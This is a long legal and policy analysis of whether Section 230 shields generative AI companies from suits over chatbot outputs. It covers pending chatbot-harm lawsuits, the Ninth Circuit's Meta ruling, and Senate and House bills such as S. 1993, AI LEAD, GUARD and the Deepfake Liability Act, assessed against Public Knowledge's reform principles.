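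Adam Raine was 16 when he killed himself after confiding in ChatGPT. His parents sued in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence in *Raine v. OpenAI*, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused his death. It says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown risk factors for self-harm for years before he used it, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports. Both statements could be true and ChatGPT could still have contributed to his death, so causation looks like a question for a jury.

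The case is now part of a coordinated group of suits in San Francisco. In July 2026 the plaintiffs' lawyers expected the group to grow from about two dozen suits to 50 or more, and the litigation could last years, according to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. In August the judge was still approving the lawyers who would lead the litigation. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI in the same court in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

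OpenAI has other defenses when a user harms someone else. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

### Winning early

Most of these defenses take time. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss *Walters* at the outset, and the court refused without explanation. OpenAI then had to go through discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence and answer questions under oath. A shield could have ended the case before that stage. Goldman counted at least six defense lawyers from three firms, for a case he thought Walters should never have brought.

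The Ninth Circuit's decision in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (August 2026) made that benefit less secure. Thousands of lawsuits allege that Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behavior and fail to protect young users. The trial judge held that Section 230 barred some of the claims but not others, and Meta appealed before the case ended. Federal courts allow this only in narrow circumstances, and one requirement is that an appeal after the final judgment would come too late to protect the appealing party's right. Meta could meet that requirement only if Section 230 gave companies a right not to face trial at all.

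The judges held that Section 230 gives companies a defense to liability, which an appeals court can still uphold after a trial. Meta pointed to the words "No cause of action may be brought," but the judges read that clause as overriding inconsistent state laws. They wrote that Congress knows how to spare a defendant the trial itself, and cited an antitrust statute that grants a right "not to bear the cost, burden, and risk of discovery and trial." The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

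Trial judges can still dismiss a case under Section 230 at the start, but companies in the Ninth Circuit can no longer appeal immediately when the judge refuses. EFF thinks this will hurt small services most, because they may have to pay for years of litigation before an appeals court agrees that Section 230 protected them. It expects many to delete lawful posts to avoid that risk. It notes that in *Roommates.com* the full Ninth Circuit said the law protects websites from "having to fight costly and protracted legal battles." EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief in the case, answers that letting parties appeal every ruling as it came would make cases longer and more expensive. EFF's concern is serious when a judge wrongly refuses to dismiss a case, but an early appeal of a correct refusal only delays the plaintiff.

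Adding chatbots to Section 230 would therefore not guarantee AI companies early dismissal of lawsuits in the federal courts of California and the other western states. Congress would have to grant immunity from suit explicitly. Even then, if the shield excluded content the company helped to create, courts would have to decide who supplied the unlawful part. In *Bouck*, the case about Meta's ad-writing tool, the judge treated that as a disputed fact, which judges usually can't settle without discovery.

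### Developers, deployers and children

Public Knowledge wants AI companies to face ordinary tort law but doesn't want Congress to add much to it. In late 2025, it criticized two Senate bills that followed the *Garcia* and *Raine* lawsuits.

The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, would create a federal product liability claim for harm caused by AI systems. As Public Knowledge describes it, a developer whose system causes harm would have to prove that it had adopted a reasonable alternative design or that none existed. The developer would also have to warn of foreseeable risks. A deployer would be liable only if it deliberately misused the system or substantially modified it in ways the developer had not authorized or anticipated.

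The group doubts that the bill is needed, since existing product liability law may already cover these harms. It also worries that a lawsuit over any one of countless deployments could ruin open-source developers, who cannot control what others do with their models. Developers who could not afford liability would then leave the market and stop releasing open models. Public Knowledge would hold deployers responsible for changes they make that cause harm.

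The group overstates part of its case when it says that an open-source developer could be strictly liable even for unforeseeable uses and despite reasonable warnings. By its own summary, the duty to warn covers only foreseeable risks, and a developer can win by showing that no better design existed. The burden of proof is a stronger objection, because a small team would have to defend its design with evidence, and perhaps with paid experts, even against a weak claim.

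These objections are also in tension with the group's argument about Section 230, though the two positions are technically compatible. Earlier in 2025 it said that a developer is at least partly responsible for what its system produces, which is enough to remove the shield. That would allow someone to sue the developer, but a court would still use tort law to decide whether the developer was at fault and how much it owes. If a deployer strips out a model's safeguards and the model then harms someone, a court could reject the developer's Section 230 defense and still find that the deployer alone was to blame.

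But the open-source developer would have to pay a lawyer to establish that, and Public Knowledge says small teams can't afford to. Its objection to AI LEAD therefore also applies in part to its own position on Section 230. The group also repeats Perault's argument that liability will keep useful models off the market, though in 2023 it was content for companies to deploy less. It can fairly reply that AI LEAD would be harsher than ordinary negligence law, but litigation costs are a problem under either.

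*Garcia* suggests that existing law can divide blame sensibly. Garcia also sued Google, saying Character.AI was built on its technology. Under the Florida law that the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied, a component's maker is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially took part in building it into a product and thereby made the product defective. Conway let the claim proceed because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app's design and supplied computing services tailored to Character.AI. Alleging only that Character.AI used technology similar to what Google had made public would not have been enough.

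Under that rule, a developer who releases an open model and has no part in what others build would be liable only for defects in the model as released, and the deployer would be liable for its own changes. This is close to what Public Knowledge wants, and it supports the group's view that Congress may not need to act. But it is one trial judge's application of one state's law to unproven allegations.

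The GUARD Act, from Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors and require them to verify users' ages. Public Knowledge objects that the bill covers any chatbot whose responses are "not fully predetermined by the developer," which would shut minors out of nearly all chatbots and could let companies leave their products unchanged for everyone else. The group would rather companies made their products safer for all users and offered teenagers a more restricted version. It does accept that companies may put erotic chatbots behind an age check.

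Lawsuits can also lead companies to shut minors out. After Garcia sued, Character.AI gave users under 18 a more restrictive model and added parental monitoring tools, which Public Knowledge praises as a prudent balance. In November 2025, with the case still pending, the company stopped letting minors have open-ended conversations. Pressure from lawmakers may have contributed, but Perault predicted this kind of retreat, and it happened without the GUARD Act.

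## Bills to exclude generative AI, and the group's own tests for reform

Congress could end the argument over current law by adding a sentence to Section 230. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal tried to do so in June 2023 with the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (S. 1993). In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023), Hawley's office called the bill a clarification and cited deepfakes, lifelike false images of real people, as an example of the harm it would address. The bill, which is less than two pages long, would exclude much more from Section 230's protection than the outputs that concern Public Knowledge.

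### What S. 1993 would have excluded

The U.S. Senate bill *To waive immunity under section 230 of the Communications Act of 1934* would add an exception to Section 230, alongside the existing ones for federal criminal law and intellectual property. Except for the clause protecting good-faith removal of objectionable material, Section 230 could no longer limit any federal or state civil claim or criminal charge against an online service if the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision" of generative AI by that service. The bill defines generative AI as a system "capable of generating novel text, video, images, audio, and other media" from prompts or other data that a person provides.

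Public Knowledge's reading of Section 230 depends on who created the unlawful content. Under S. 1993, a plaintiff would not have to show that the AI wrote the unlawful part, or any part, of the content. In a letter to Senate leaders that R Street Institute (2023) signed and published, civil liberties groups and think tanks gave the example of a musician who writes libelous lyrics and has a platform's AI tool sing them. The musician supplied the whole libel, so under the *Roommates.com* test the platform would have a good argument for protection. S. 1993 would remove that protection because the platform provided the tool.

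Moderation is a more serious problem. S. 1993 would probably undo the result in *Ryan v. X Corp.*, where a website kept its protection while moderating with generative AI. The signatories point out that courts dismiss most moderation lawsuits under Section 230's core sentence. The good-faith clause would remain, but it protects only the removal of posts, and good faith is a question of fact that a judge can seldom settle at the start of a case. If a social network ran every post through an AI filter and the filter missed a libel, the victim could argue that the network's conduct involved the use of generative AI. That argument would not work against a network with no filter, so moderating could increase a network's legal risk, as it did for Prodigy.

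The signatories overstate the danger when they say that a platform could become liable for all its users' posts just by offering predictive text. The AI has to be involved in the conduct behind the claim, so a post that someone typed unaided should not count. But they note that a platform can't reliably tell whether a user wrote a post with the platform's AI tool and pasted it in later. A plaintiff could allege this, and the platform might have to go through discovery to disprove it.

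They also object to exposing services to state laws. In March 2023, a Texas legislator proposed making online services liable for letting residents see information that helps them obtain abortion pills. Section 230 would have blocked such a law. Under S. 1993, Texas could have enforced it against a service whenever generative AI was involved, even if a user had written every word. Public Knowledge's reading of Section 230 would still protect services from such a law for what users write, but only the First Amendment would protect a chatbot's own answers about abortion.

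Another of the letter's objections is weaker. S. 1993 would strip protection from services but not from users, so the signatories fear that someone could trick ChatGPT into writing a libel, repost it and escape liability while OpenAI was sued. But a user who manipulates a model into producing a libel is at least partly responsible for creating it, so current Section 230 does not protect that user.

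### Search summaries

Techdirt objected to what the bill would do to search engines. Courts have protected the snippets that Google's software takes from other people's pages. Techdirt's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill* gives the example of a person who sues over an automatically generated summary they find defamatory. Google would probably still win because it did not know the summary was false, but it might have to go through discovery or even a trial first. Unlike Google, a start-up may not be able to afford that.

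Whether this counts against Public Knowledge depends on the kind of summary. If a search engine uses a generative model to choose a passage and then displays it word for word, the group would treat that as publishing, but S. 1993 would expose the search engine to lawsuits. If the model writes a new paragraph, the group already considers the paragraph the company's own content, and the bill would change nothing. In that case, Techdirt's objection applies to Public Knowledge's reading of the statute rather than to the bill.

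Techdirt also asks why Hawley and Blumenthal would need a bill if Section 230 didn't already protect AI companies. That is a decent debating point but weak legal evidence, because legislators often write a rule they think already exists into law when they don't trust courts to recognize it.

### The attempt to pass it without a vote

On December 13, 2023, Hawley asked the Senate to pass S. 1993 by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican and the party's senior member on the Commerce Committee, blocked it. He complained that the committee had not debated the bill or heard testimony on it, according to the transcript in Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill*. He also worried about losing ground to China, and said American AI start-ups had raised over $38 billion that year, more than 14 times the investment in Chinese ones.

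Hawley reminded Cruz that he had once favored simply letting people sue technology companies. Cruz replied that he still liked liability as a tool, but in a "focused, targeted way," according to the Congressional Record (2023). In arguing for the bill, Hawley said that Johnson & Johnson stopped putting asbestos in baby powder because people sued, an argument close to Public Knowledge's case for tort law.

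He had less support for his claim to the Senate that parents could do nothing in court if a chatbot urged their child to commit suicide. Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI later survived a motion to dismiss without any new exclusion from Section 230, which the company did not invoke.

Public Knowledge did not sign the coalition letter, nor does it appear in the longer list of signatories in TechFreedom's *Eliminating Section 230 for AI Puts All User Generated Content at Risk*. CCIA (2023), a technology trade association, announced separately that it had joined. Public Knowledge does not appear to have taken a public position on S. 1993. In its 2025 post on reform, the group noted that uncertainty about AI had led to "at least one legislative proposal" to settle the matter, but it neither endorsed nor criticized the proposal. The group could have signed the letter without abandoning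 its reading of Section 230, since the signatories acknowledged that the law's defenders disagree about whether it covers AI, so its absence is weak evidence of what it thought of the bill's drafting.

S. 1993 never got out of committee, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### The bill that Carson had in mind

The Senate Commerce Committee, now chaired by Cruz, held a hearing on March 18, 2026, to mark Section 230's 30th anniversary. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, testified. In *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* (2026), he agrees with Public Knowledge that Section 230's text does not protect a company from claims over its model's outputs. The company chooses the training data, fine-tunes the model and sets the terms on which it runs. He adds that Section 230 may still protect a platform that hosts posts its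 users made with AI tools.

Carson nevertheless wants Congress to write the rule into law, because courts can stray from a statute's plain text. His example is *Zeran v. America Online*, a 1997 appeals court decision which held that Section 230 protected online services even after someone had told them about a specific harmful post. The bookstore standard from the CompuServe case therefore no longer applied to them. Carson thinks Congress left a gap, a court filled it, and people have argued about the result since. The comparison has some force, but *Zeran* involved a user's post, to which the statute at least clearly applied. A court would have to stretch the text further to treat something a chatbot made up as information from "another" provider.

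Carson urged senators to "move swiftly" to pass legislation from Hawley and Durbin, who sponsored the AI LEAD Act, the product liability bill that Public Knowledge criticized. But a footnote in the republished version, *Learning From Section 230*, identifies the bill as S. 1993, which Hawley wrote with Blumenthal. Carson seems to have confused the co-sponsors, and the bill he wanted passed had lapsed more than a year earlier.

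The *AI LEAD Act* (2025) does not mention Section 230, so it would not expressly exclude generative AI from the statute's protection. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg, in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, nonetheless reads the bill as "foreclosing potential arguments" for Section 230 immunity because it classifies AI systems as products. That classification helps plaintiffs whose claims concern a system's design. But the bill also covers reputational injury, and a claim over a libelous answer seems much closer to a complaint about published content. A company could still raise Section 230 against such a claim, as Google did against the federal claim in *Gonzalez*. A court might decide that the newer statute prevails, but Congress could avoid the dispute by adding a sentence to the bill saying that Section 230 does not apply.

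### A newer exclusion

In December 2025, Representatives Jake Auchincloss and Celeste Maloy introduced the *Deepfake Liability Act*, a House bill that would address AI in Section 230 itself. It would amend the definition of an information content provider so that creating or developing content includes doing so "through solicitation, encouragement, or the use of a generative model." Auchincloss's office (2025) says this would clarify that Section 230 does not cover AI-generated content.

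This is closer to Public Knowledge's reading than S. 1993 is, because immunity would still depend on who created or developed a particular item. Courts could also keep asking whether the service contributed materially to what made the item unlawful, since they derived that test from the word "development." A platform that used AI to fix the grammar of a libelous post would then have a reasonable defense.

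The wording does not say who is using the model when a person types a prompt into a chatbot. It could be the person, the company that offers the chatbot, or both. If a court decided that only the person was using it, the amendment would do little for someone the chatbot libeled. The words "solicitation" and "encouragement" are a bigger risk to ordinary speech, and they have nothing to do with AI. A website that invites tenants to report bad landlords is soliciting complaints, so it might become responsible for every false one.

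The bill would also make Section 230's core protection conditional. A service would have to run a reasonable process for preventing and handling cyberstalking and sexual deepfakes, keep certain records and remove reported material within 48 hours. Public Knowledge's *Assessing Section 230 Reform Proposals in the 119th Congress* criticizes these conditions because the group expects platforms to delete satire and journalism rather than check whether a complaint is genuine. It also notes that automated filters that search for copies often catch lawful material. It doesn't discuss the clause on generative models, the only part of the bill that would put something like the group's own view of AI into law.

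By December 2026, Congress had not enacted any exclusion for generative AI, and S. 1993 did not appear to have been reintroduced. The House bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. A clarification may have become less urgent, since few people now defend blanket protection. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, a July 2026 commentary, describes it as "generally acknowledged" that Section 230 does not apply to companies providing generative AI services. That is too strong, because no court has ruled on whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answer and EFF still sees a gray area.

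### Repeal

While an exclusion removes one category from Section 230, several members of Congress want to repeal the whole law. A bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham would end it after two years, on the theory that a deadline would force Congress to agree on a replacement. The *PROTECT Act* (2026), from Representative Jimmy Patronis, would repeal it outright. On the day of the Commerce hearing, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft AI law of nearly 300 pages that would also repeal Section 230 after two years, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. The table of contents published by her office lists both the repeal and a duty of care for chatbot developers.

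Lima-Strong (2026) reports in *Transcript* that senators from both parties at the hearing largely rejected repealing Section 230, though they did not agree on a narrower change. Cruz had once called for total repeal but now feared that it would lead platforms to censor more to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Public Knowledge campaigned against repeal in early 2026, arguing that it would not reduce harm from chatbots because Section 230 doesn't cover AI outputs anyway. This legal claim rests on the short note on AI in its 2025 post. If the note is right, repeal would do almost nothing for someone harmed by a chatbot, and it would remove protection from every website with a comments section. If a court disagreed with the note, repeal would help that person, but so would excluding generative AI from Section 230, with far less harm to everyone else. The argument against repeal therefore holds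 even if the group is wrong about current law. The group can't say as confidently that Congress has no need to act on AI.

Public Knowledge's main objection to repeal concerns social media. Its paper *Repealing Section 230 Won’t Protect Kids Online* repeats the group's warning that platforms would either delete too much or stop moderating. It adds that cautious platforms would remove discussions of sexual health and abuse that teenagers rely on, and would scan private messages for anything risky. The group blames the harm to children mostly on how companies design their products, and says courts already let many design claims go ahead.

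### The group's two amendments

In its 2025 post, Public Knowledge proposes two changes of its own. The first would remove Section 230 immunity for paid advertising. Ads get less First Amendment protection than other speech, platforms choose to carry them for money, and every major platform already screens them. Liability would give platforms a reason to screen them better.

This amendment would help the plaintiffs in the lawsuits over Meta's scam ads more than an AI exclusion would. The investors in *Bouck* got past Section 230 only by alleging that Meta's AI had written part of the ads, which the financial professionals in *Suddeth* did not allege. If Section 230 did not cover paid ads, neither group would have had to argue about who wrote them. Both would still have had to prove the rest of their claims, and *Bouck* would still have failed under the securities law that ended it.

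The other amendment would state that Section 230 does not protect design features that express nothing on behalf of the platform or its users. The group's examples come from more than 200 pending cases and include weak parental controls, obstacles to deleting an account, and autoplay. It concedes that, in theory, the law already does not protect such features, but it wants the amendment because judges disagree about which features count. It says the change would only let plaintiffs make their case in court.

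That reasoning would also support a clarification on AI, which the group already considers outside Section 230, too. One difference is that courts have issued conflicting rulings on design and none on chatbot answers. But waiting for a conflict means some injured people will lose their cases before the law is clarified.

The design amendment would also be hard to draft, and the group is inconsistent about where the line should go. Its post on repeal lists "recommendation systems that amplify risky behavior" among design choices that are not third-party speech. But its assessment of reform bills criticizes the Algorithm Accountability Act, from Senators John Curtis and Mark Kelly, for treating recommendations as different from editorial judgment "when they're actually the same thing." The second position matches the one the group took in *Gonzalez*. If Congress followed the first, it could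 expose platforms to liability for recommendations, which the group had asked the Supreme Court to protect.

### Testing an AI exclusion against the group's principles

In its scorecard for the current Congress, Public Knowledge rates whether each bill is likely to advance each of the group's 2021 principles, run contrary to it, or have a neutral or mixed effect. The scorecard omits bills that would simply repeal or sunset Section 230. Its categories are liability for deepfakes, moderation of lawful content and algorithmic recommendations. None covers a general exclusion for generative AI, so anyone assessing such an exclusion has to apply the group's principles themselves.

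In concept, an exclusion fits some of Public Knowledge's principles for reform well. It concerns what a company's own product generates, so it addresses the platform's conduct and leaves users' speech alone. It also applies regardless of the output's viewpoint. It fits less well with the principle that lawmakers should first establish that removing Section 230's protection would address the harm. If the law already leaves outputs unprotected, an exclusion would only make that certain, so plaintiffs would not have to establish it in court.

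S. 1993 is flawed in its details. It has no exemption for small services, so a volunteer who runs a Mastodon server and uses an open model to catch spam could lose protection along with Meta. The bill would also make it risky for platforms to offer writing aids, and a cautious platform would remove them or restrict what users could post with them. People who write in a second language, or who have a disability that makes typing difficult, may depend on these aids.

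A safer exclusion would cover only content that the service's own model generated, and only where the model supplied the unlawful part. Daphne Keller, a platform law specialist at Stanford and a former Google lawyer, offered the senators a comparison from a housing case against Facebook. As she described the allegations, users uploaded lawful apartment listings and Facebook added racial targeting that made them illegal. She thought Section 230 should not apply because Facebook had added the illegal part. On the same principle, a platform would keep its protection if its AI translated a user's libel faithfully, but lose it if the AI added an accusation. Ranking, hosting and moderating other people's posts would stay protected, whether or not the platform used AI to do it.

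Such a rule would cost more to apply than S. 1993. The parties would have to find out what the user typed and what the model added, and the company usually holds the records of both. That burden could fall on a firm regardless of its size or the strength of its defense.

Congress would also have to avoid implying that Section 230 had protected AI companies before the exclusion. At the hearing, Senator Brian Schatz raised the same worry about lawsuits over platform design. He was wary of writing a new statute because he didn't want to "stipulate" that the law needed changing when it might already allow those claims. An exclusion could avoid the problem by stating that it implies nothing about how Section 230 applied to earlier outputs, but neither S. 1993 nor the Deepfake Liability Act does this.
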